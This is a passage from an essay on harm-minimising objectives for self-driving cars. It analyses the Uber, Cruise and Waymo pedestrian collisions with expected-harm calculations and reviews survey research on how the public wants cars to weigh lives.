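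Another reply to the objection is to have the car explain its decisions in words. Some driving models include a language model that can produce a reasoning trace, a written account of its reasoning before the car acts. Waymo uses a language model to give its driving system "hints", such as a warning to turn round because a vehicle is on fire ahead, but says it is too slow for real-time control. A model that slow could not explain a decision made in the last half-second before a crash. Because a trace is itself an output of the model, it may also be plausible without being the real cause of the action. To find out, engineers would have to edit the trace, for example by deleting a mention of a cyclist, and see whether the car's path changed.

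Scenario testing does not depend on an explanation. Engineers could run the car through the broken-down van scene thousands of times, changing only the number of people in the van or the distance to the cyclist, and record when it changes course. This would show which trade-offs the car makes, even if nobody had chosen them. If the car could detect how many people were in the van but hit it just as often with five inside as with one, it would not be minimising total harm.

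The results apply only to situations like those in the test. The learned driver that Distelzweig and colleagues tested caused a collision in 0.5% of difficult scenes when copies of it drove the other cars. The collision rate was 21.2% when the other cars replayed the recorded movements of real traffic, though that test is partly unfair because recorded cars cannot brake to avoid a collision. The rate was 4.6% when the other cars were controlled by a model that had learned to imitate human drivers and could react, still about nine times the rate with copies.

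## Why is the objective hard to apply on a real road?

Neither Li and Okhrin's learned driver nor the Munich planner had to deal with errors in the car's own sensors. On a real road, a car must identify what is around it, predict how those things will move and estimate how much harm a collision would cause, all in time to act. If it gets any of these wrong, the trajectory with the lowest calculated harm may not be the safest.

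Official records describe three collisions in which such estimates mattered. They involved an Uber test car in 2018, a Cruise taxi in 2023 and a Waymo taxi in 2026. Each car hit a pedestrian, and none had to choose between victims.

### Identifying what is there

Suppose a car detects a low, dark shape in its lane at night, which could be a fallen person or a bin bag. Call the probability that it is a person q. If the car goes straight on, it will hit the shape, with a harm of 0.6 if it is a person and none if it is a bag. If the car swerves, it has a 0.3 chance of hitting a vehicle with two people in it, with a harm of 0.1 to each. The expected harms are:

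- Straight on: 0.6q
- Swerve: 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.06

Swerving is better only if q exceeds 0.1. Suppose the perception software estimates q at 0.2 when it is really 0.05. The planner compares an expected harm of 0.12 for going straight on with 0.06 for swerving, so the car swerves. The true expected harm of going straight on was 0.03, so the car has doubled the expected harm and moved it on to two people who were in no danger. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the software estimates q at 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the car drives straight on, at an expected harm of 0.12 instead of 0.06.

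Errors in q matter most near the threshold. A car that estimates q at 0.6 when it is really 0.9 will swerve either way, because both values are above the threshold. Engineers can check the estimates by collecting 100 shapes that the software scored at 0.2 and counting how many were people. About 20 should be, and a count of 5 would show that the software overestimates. But the sample has to resemble the emergency, and recordings of half-hidden people lying in dark roads are scarce.

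Braking makes the decision less sensitive to such errors. If the car can slow enough to reduce the harm to a person from 0.6 to 0.2, staying in lane has an expected harm of 0.2q, and swerving is better only if q exceeds 0.3. The software's estimate of q, 0.2, is still wrong, but it is below that threshold, so the car correctly stays in lane.

Uber's software had a more basic problem, because it kept changing its classification of what it had detected. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with a human operator supervising at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, obtained the software's records. This table summarises the account in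 the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
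| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman walking across the road, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along a lane. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were at a marked crossing, although Uber's operators had reported people crossing elsewhere.

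A minimum-suffering objective would have made no difference during most of those five seconds, because the software put the probability of hitting her close to zero. Even a very large weight on her injury would have left the expected harm near zero.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed and accounted for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which avoided the collision. The simulation shows that Uber had fixed these faults, but it tested the software only on a crash the engineers already knew about.

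### Predicting where people will go

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan, and a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

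While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

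The Nissan would have done her the same harm whatever the Cruise car did, so that harm cancels out when a planner compares trajectories. The car's choice should have depended on the chance that she would end up in front of it. Suppose there was a 2% chance that she would run back or be thrown there, with a harm of 0.5. Driving on then had an expected harm of 0.01, and slowing down would have removed most of that harm while delaying the car by a second or two. A planner that minimised harm would have slowed down, but only if its prediction software had given that outcome a realistic probability.

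The woman entered the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent found that braking at that instant would still have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect software to track a pedestrian through such an event, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the car had reason enough to slow down because a pedestrian was stranded in the next lane with a vehicle heading for her, and that it didn't need to predict exactly how she would fly through the air.

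Koopman is right about this case, but a car can't allow for everything a pedestrian might do and still drive at a useful speed. A person who starts running can cover roughly 10 metres in two seconds, so anyone within 10 metres of the lane might soon be in it. On a shopping street that includes almost everybody, so the car would have to drive very slowly. The planner therefore has to treat some possible movements as too unlikely to matter, but Cruise's software ruled out too many.

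### Estimating the injury

An error in the estimated harm changes the threshold for swerving. If hitting the person in the lane would do a harm of 0.3 rather than the estimated 0.6, swerving is better only if q exceeds 0.2. A car can measure its own speed accurately, but it can only roughly estimate how a person will fall and what they will strike.

The Cruise crash shows that injury formulas based on the change in velocity can miss serious harm. After the first impact, the car dragged the woman along the road at up to 7.7 mph. Such a formula would predict little harm at that speed, because people hit by the front of a slow car are usually not badly hurt. It doesn't account for how the wheels and the road surface injure someone trapped underneath. Engineers could write a separate formula for people lying in the road, but the planner could use it only if the perception software recognised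 that someone was there.

### Acting in time

In Tempe, the Uber car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms. The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the human operator took over, but the operator was streaming a video on her phone. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber permitted only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow down gradually and sound an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

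The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. The braking rule was designed to avoid collisions and did not account for the benefit of making one less severe. A planner that minimised expected harm would have braked at once. Based on the car's recorded speeds, this would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under Uber's original limits, which let braking force build up slowly, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed later. The objective would therefore have made the collision less severe and might have saved her life.

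The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber has since kept Volvo's system running alongside its own, so that a mistake in one doesn't necessarily disable both.

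Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers the software in 1,194 cars, recalled because the cars might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast from behind. It lists eight collisions that might be related. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

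A calculation of expected harm still strongly favours braking. Suppose that braking hard for a false alarm has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end crash with a total harm of 0.05, giving an expected harm of 0.0005, and that failing to brake for a person causes a harm of 0.6. The car should then brake whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 in 1,200, so it should brake even if 999 in every 1,000 alarms are false.

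Passengers would not put up with frequent false alarms for long. The minimum-suffering objective leaves out their discomfort because it isn't an injury. Engineers have to improve perception until false alarms are rare. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### The child in Santa Monica

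A Waymo car braked promptly but still hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was empty and travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

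Waymo's main defence is a comparison with a human driver. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph (22 km/h). If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the difference between that speed and the car's 6 mph comes from the modelled human starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later.

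Critics usually object that Waymo's earlier models begin only when a conflict is already visible. The objection applies strongly near a school because, as MotorBox notes, people there expect children to do unexpected things. Waymo's later Reference Driver covers more of what leads up to a crash.

Anticipation could have mattered as much as fast reactions. Assuming a one-second reaction time, if the modelled human driver had already slowed to 15 mph because of the school, and the child had appeared at the same distance, the driver would have hit the child at about 8 mph instead of 14. The Waymo reacts faster, and at 15 mph it would have stopped before reaching the child. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car's speed was therefore legal, but slightly too high for it to stop in time.

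Two federal agencies, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), are investigating the collision. NHTSA (2026), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its inquiry within a week and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that the inquiry will focus on whether the car used appropriate caution. The agencies' first accounts differ slightly. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026.

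Once the child was visible, a minimum-suffering objective would probably have changed nothing, because hard braking was the obvious way to reduce the harm. It could have made the car drive more slowly beforehand. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds to every 100 metres, and the car had no passengers to delay. To do this, the planner would have had to include possible harm to a child hidden from the car's sensors, using an estimate of how often children step out from behind cars near a school at half past eight in the morning.

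### Steering as well as braking

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car for situations like the one in Santa Monica, in which the car detects a pedestrian late. They chose the four most frequent types of collision from German records of 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured. These four types covered about three quarters of the cases. When the car predicts a collision, it generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each and carries out the one with the lowest risk. The estimate accounts for uncertainty about where the pedestrian will go.

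In tests with a real vehicle, the software ran fast enough for emergencies, and steering avoided some collisions that braking alone would not have. Allowing for uncertainty also made the car's decisions safer than using a single predicted path. If the car cannot avoid a pedestrian, it can try to turn a frontal impact into a glancing one.

Tolksdorf and colleagues kept the car within its lane, in line with current regulations on emergency steering. A car 2 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres can move at most 0.75 metres to either side, which takes about half a second at a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². That may be enough to miss someone at the edge of the lane, but not someone in the middle. Staying in the lane also keeps the car away from people in the next lane, so the system largely avoids weighing one person's injury against another's. They also limited how sharply the car could turn,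 so that a human driver could regain control if the system failed.

### After the impact

After running over the woman in San Francisco, the Cruise car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then started moving again with her underneath. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on how its software classified the collision. The software misclassified this one as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of the traffic.

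Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises two other errors that Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged the car's own position. The car dragged her about 20 feet and stopped only because her body had made one of the wheels spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, even though one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

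The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to make the situation safer, so the car was following a crude version of harm minimisation when it dragged the pedestrian.

The objective would have kept the car still if the planner had allowed for the chance that somebody was underneath. Suppose that waiting in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rear-end crash with a harm of 0.1, for an expected harm of 0.0001, and that moving off does a further harm of 0.5 if somebody is under the car. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is there is below 1 in 5,000. Moments earlier, it had braked for an object that it treated as a possible vulnerable road user, and it had no evidence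 that this person had got clear. If the planner had instead treated the software's best guess as certain, a side impact with nobody underneath, it would have calculated that pulling over reduced the risk.

Cruise changed its software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Koopman recommends that a car should normally wait for a remote operator after hitting something. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. The Waymo in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost at once, and an operator in Michigan called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb.

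Waiting is also risky. A car that stops on a railway crossing or catches fire should not wait for somebody to answer. Remote staff can also be overwhelmed, as Waymo's were during the San Francisco power cut. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to pull over because the company had faced so much criticism for blocking traffic.

### Cars that always give way

In most of these calculations, the safest action is to slow down or stop. A car that follows them will often hold up traffic, and pedestrians may take advantage of it because they can rely on it to stop more than they can rely on a human driver.

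To estimate the delay roughly, suppose people step into the road at random moments and the car needs a clear gap of five seconds before it can pass.

| People step out, on average | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Every 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Every 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Every second | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

The wait rises much faster than the number of people, so a fairly small change in how people behave can turn a tolerable street into an impassable one for such cars. Outside a railway station at rush hour, they might hardly move.

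A planner plans only a few seconds ahead, and at each moment stopping is the least harmful choice. But if stopping every time teaches people to walk out without looking, some of them will do so in front of a human driver, or of an automated car that is too close to stop. Minimising harm more carefully over those few seconds cannot solve this. A policy that minimised harm over several years might sometimes have the car keep going when someone steps out. This would be convincing only if it carried a real risk of hitting someone, and few people would accept a company deliberately frightening pedestrians for their own good.

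Most of the remaining remedies lie outside the car. Cities could add signals and barriers, or fine people who obstruct traffic, although that would restrict walking, as Streetsblog's writers fear. These measures would do little against someone who wants to rob or harass a passenger, because that person can stop the car just by standing in front of it. Passing pedestrians have already vandalised stationary Uber test cars in two of the 37 incidents.

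### Testing for rare events

Cruise estimated in its 2023 recall report that a fault in how its cars responded to a collision could lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a fleet covers N miles without an event, engineers can be 95% confident that the event happens no more than three times every N miles on average. To confirm that a repair had made these crashes rarer than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without one, or 300 million miles for a rate below once in 100 million.

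A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would take between about seven weeks and a year and a half. Choices between victims are even harder to test. If a car faced one every 90 million miles, observing 30 would take 2.7 billion miles, or nearly 13 years at Waymo's rate.

Repeating the same route doesn't establish the risk much better. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. By the same rule of thumb, that many trips without a death show only that the risk of a death is probably below 1 in 17,000 per trip.

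Developers therefore rely on simulators and test tracks, where they can stage a dangerous event as often as they like. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, rebuilt the Tempe crash on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. But developers can only stage events that someone has thought of, and few engineers would have written a test in which one vehicle throws a pedestrian under another. The Cruise car's components worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for that situation, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure that ordinary checks might have caught.

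Real crashes are useful because they reveal events that nobody thought to test, but only if companies disclose them fully. Cruise (2024) published Quinn Emanuel's finding that more than 100 of its employees already knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian when the company met regulators the next day. Cruise intended a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

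Near misses offer more data than collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians but only five collisions. Engineers could use the conflicts to check how early a car detected each person and how accurately it predicted their path. They would learn much less about what a car does after an impact, such as when a person is under the wheels.

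## What do people want the car to do?

Even a car with perfect sensors would need somebody to decide how to weigh its passenger's risk against a pedestrian's. Researchers have used surveys and simulators to find out what the public would choose, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### Approving of a car but not buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online studies of Americans in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science published the following year. They found participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

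In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second study, with 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives that could be saved.

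The third study asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with somebody else, in some cases a relative. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts a version of the questions to language models. In its example, a car is crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and it can either hit them or plunge into the river with you and your relative inside. Bonnefon's participants rated the sacrifice above the middle of the moral scale even when a relative was in the car. But their median stated likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

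In a fourth study, 267 people answered questions by dividing 100 points between different kinds of programming. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but only 33 as one participants would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because each person has a reason to make a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose that a town has a million residents, who all own cars and all walk, and that ten times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. A resident's yearly risk of dying this way depends on everyone's cars:

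| | Other people's cars minimise deaths | Other people's cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's car minimises deaths | 10 in a million | 110 in a million |
| Resident's car protects its passenger | Almost 0 | 100 in a million |

The resident is safer in a car that protects him, whatever the other cars do. But if everybody chooses such a car, each resident's risk is 100 in a million instead of 10.

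Governments often solve such problems with laws, and some require children to be vaccinated before starting school. The fifth study asked 376 people about a law requiring the sacrifice, and average support stayed below the middle of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 out of 100 for an unregulated car and 21 for one whose programming the government had regulated to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

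Whether the law saves lives overall depends on how much it delays the adoption of driverless cars. If a fully driverless United States had one dilemma a day, each with one passenger and ten pedestrians, the law would save about 3,300 lives a year. If driverless cars also prevented 90% of the country's 40,000 annual road deaths, the law would do more harm than good once it reduced the number of driverless cars by more than about 8%. Participants' answers suggest a much larger drop, but they had just imagined their own deaths, so they may have been more reluctant than real buyers would be.

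The researchers say that Mechanical Turk users may not represent the American public, and that attitudes to such a new issue may change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys of this kind. The question about buying has become less relevant because most people who ride in driverless cars today hire them for a single trip.

### The Moral Machine

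Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that turned the dilemmas into an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In one example, a car's brakes have failed. If it goes straight, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside it. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer, and cannot answer that the two are equally bad.

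A session has 13 dilemmas, which vary nine things: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. Several of these change at once, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. The probability that players spared the young was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the old, so they chose the young about three times out of four.

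Players most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. They only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers and keeping the car on course. Of the individual characters, they were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

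The preference for saving more lives supports the minimum-suffering objective, and the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians fits its rule that everyone counts equally. The preference for saving the young fits better with counting years of life lost than with counting deaths. But no measure of injury would justify saving an executive over a homeless person.

The team compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its players showed a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. Its players showed stronger preferences for the young, women and fit people than players elsewhere, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

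Some differences between countries were linked to culture or economy. Players in individualistic countries cared more about saving the greater number. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. By comparison, a player's age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference.

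The sample is so large that these figures have almost no random error, but its size doesn't correct for who chose to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their players probably resembled the technically minded people interested in driverless cars, and say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word.

They also acknowledge that the game is technologically unrealistic. Every outcome is certain, and the car identifies every character perfectly. Uber's software in Tempe could not reliably identify a pedestrian, so a car is unlikely to recognise that someone is an executive. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) repeats two other common criticisms, that the choices are too simple and that the format is too much like a game.

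### Allowing people to choose equality

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that the Moral Machine's forced choices had created some of the preferences it recorded. The two psychologists asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between two groups, as in the Moral Machine, and their answers closely matched its results. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

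When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat the sexes equally, 97.9% did. About 80% also wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The Moral Machine team replied that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third, which made equality sound more attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried a version in which the car decided whom to save and kill without considering personal features. At least 85% of people still preferred equality on sex, fitness and status, but the Moral Machine team pointed out that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. With this wording, 53% now wanted the car to spare the law-abiding.

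The team also analysed unpublished data on 585,531 players from an optional page of the game, where players could set a slider for each preference, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Each slider usually started at a position that the game had estimated from the player's own choices, which may have influenced the result, but the pattern was similar for only the sliders that players had moved.

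| Preference | Moral Machine choices | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Strong | Strong | Most chose more people |
| Humans over pets | Strong | Strong | Not asked |
| Young over old | Strong | Strong | Most chose equality |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | Moderate | Strong | Depended on the wording |
| High status over low | Clear | Most often equal | Most chose equality |
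| Women over men | Weak | Most often equal | Most chose equality |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Most often equal | Most chose equality |

Saving more people is the only preference that all three methods tested and supported. The preference for humans over pets also seems reliable. The evidence on age is mixed. Players favoured the young even when they could choose equal treatment, but most people in the more representative samples did not. Preferences based on sex and status largely disappeared once people could reject them.

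### Replacing certain death with risk

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people in four experiments to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. People who support saving the greater number may therefore object to doing so when the passenger faces a high risk and the pedestrians only a small one. A calculation of expected harm would account for this difference in risk.

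Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied a situation with no emergency. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and asked each person to move it left or right. The chance of any collision was very small, and lowest with the car in the middle, but a collision would kill everyone involved. Moving closer to one neighbour made a crash with that neighbour more likely and a crash with the other less likely.

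Suppose a self-driving car has a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right. If it drives midway between them, its chance of hitting each is 1 in a million. Moving right halves the chance of hitting the car on the left and doubles the chance of hitting the one on the right, so the chance of any crash rises from 2 to 2.5 in a million. But if the self-driving car is empty, expected deaths fall from 6 to 4.5 per million trips. With a passenger in it, they fall from 8 to 7, although the passenger's own risk rises by a quarter.

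On average, participants moved the self-driving car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, so they were not just trying to avoid collisions. They moved it about as far when they imagined sitting in it themselves. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend puts the car about 11 steps from the middle when it is empty and 8 when the participant is inside, out of roughly 50 steps available. That difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up, 92% of participants correctly said that the middle was safest for the self-driving car, which suggests that people in the main study knew they were accepting extra risk for others.

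Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be less serious when people face risks instead of certain death. This is plausible, but their participants accepted a small increase in a tiny risk and did not have to say which car they would buy. Their results conflict more clearly with Roy's claim that the public will only accept cars that protect their occupants in every scenario.

### Simulators and everyday traffic

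*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), a virtual-reality driving study, found that people generally steered to spare the greatest number, even when that meant sacrificing themselves. Cecchini and colleagues report that later simulator studies found much the same, though pavements and crossings could make people less willing to sacrifice somebody. The sacrifice in a simulator is imaginary, so these studies are better evidence of what people think they should do than of what they would do on a road.

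People may object to a computer making the choice at all, whatever rule it follows, and engineers cannot meet that objection by adjusting the weights in a cost function. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants. The decision could sacrifice a pedestrian in one experiment and the driver in the other. Participants in both preferred to leave the decision to a human driver.

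Cecchini and colleagues studied ordinary traffic, in which nobody's life was in danger. They asked 457 professional ethicists and a separate group of lay people to judge a driver's conduct, and varied whether the driver had good or bad motives, whether he obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. The driver's motives strongly and consistently affected both groups' judgements, while rule-breaking and collisions had less reliable effects. The ethicists tended to agree with one another even when they held different moral theories.

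If people judge cars in the same way, minimising harm may not be enough to win their approval. A car has no motives, but the researchers suggest that people may read character into its goals and the way it accelerates and brakes. A taxi that squeezes past a cyclist without touching her could seem callous, even if it calculated the risk correctly.

### Letting passengers choose

One response to this disagreement is to let people choose for themselves. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposed a control with settings for different moral principles. The passenger would choose one, and the manufacturer would only have to provide the settings and make sure the car followed them.

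Lin had already argued against an "ethics setting" in an August 2014 Wired article. One owner might set the car to value his own life above all others, another to value all lives equally and minimise total harm, and a third to minimise her legal liability. Manufacturers might hope that letting owners choose would relieve them of blame, but Lin objected that the owner might then be solely responsible for the result. He wanted the industry to develop ethical standards, and regulators to do so if it would not or could not.

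Millar, who had compared the choice to a patient's medical decision, replied the following month in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics* (2014). Millar suggested treating a failure to get the owner's informed consent on serious moral questions as a kind of product defect, for which the manufacturer would be liable.

Responsibility alone is not a decisive objection to the proposal, because Contissa and colleagues openly describe the choice as a burden on the passenger. The social dilemma is a bigger problem. If residents of the imaginary town could each set their own knob, they would all choose, out of self-interest, the setting that protects the passenger, and their risk would be ten times what it could have been.

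A knob could work by changing the weight on harm to the passenger. In the case of the taxi and the broken-down van, a weight of 1 is the minimum-suffering objective and sends the taxi into the cycle lane. The taxi makes the same choice at any weight between about 0.3 and 17, so a moderately selfish setting changes nothing in this case. Below that range, it steers into the bollard and spares everyone else. Above it, the taxi mounts the pavement and hits the pedestrian to save its passenger from an expected harm of only 0.03. Regulators could allow a knob with a limited range, but it would make no difference in many emergencies.

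Shared cars raise a further difficulty because two passengers may want different settings. A taxi company would probably choose one setting for its whole fleet, leaving passengers with no more say than before.

### What a majority can justify

Awad and colleagues make a practical case for consulting the public. A rule that ethicists agreed was right would still achieve nothing if citizens disliked it so much that they refused to use the cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports that road traffic kills about 1.3 million people a year worldwide, and driverless cars might prevent many of these deaths if people were willing to use them. Another argument, based on fairness, is that pedestrians and cyclists should have a say in how the car distributes risk, because they bear some of it without having bought a car or hired a taxi.

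A rule isn't right just because it is popular. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a game forced people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might show racial bias, but nobody should program a car to follow them. The preference based on social status in the Moral Machine was a milder example, and players rejected it when they set the sliders. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences should not be the main basis for ethical policy.

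Some researchers give more weight to how people behave. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of simulator studies, quotes the view that any ethical decision-making system should be based on the decisions humans make in the same context. This has the same problem as training a car on human driving, because somebody still has to judge which decisions are worth copying.

It is also unclear which majority a regulator should follow. In the 2015 surveys, most people thought cars should sacrifice a passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they opposed a law requiring it and did not want to buy such a car. People can consistently think an act is right without wanting the state to enforce it or wanting to pay for it themselves. Their moral judgement is better evidence of what is fair than their buying intentions, which are more useful for predicting whether the cars would sell.

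Surveys can also warn policymakers about objections they will have to answer. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who decide children should get no special priority, as official guidelines in Germany imply, must be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child in a dilemma. For this purpose, the reasons behind people's answers are more useful than the totals. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) looked for such reasons by interviewing 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate driverless cars. They presented two dilemmas, then changed the details to see which principles led the experts to change their minds or stand firm.

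Cecchini and colleagues favour combining the public's intuitions with the judgement of ethicists, policymakers, engineers and drivers. Engineers would need more than the survey results to build a planner. Most people want the car to save more lives, but that preference does not determine which measure of harm it should use.

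## What do laws and official guidelines allow?

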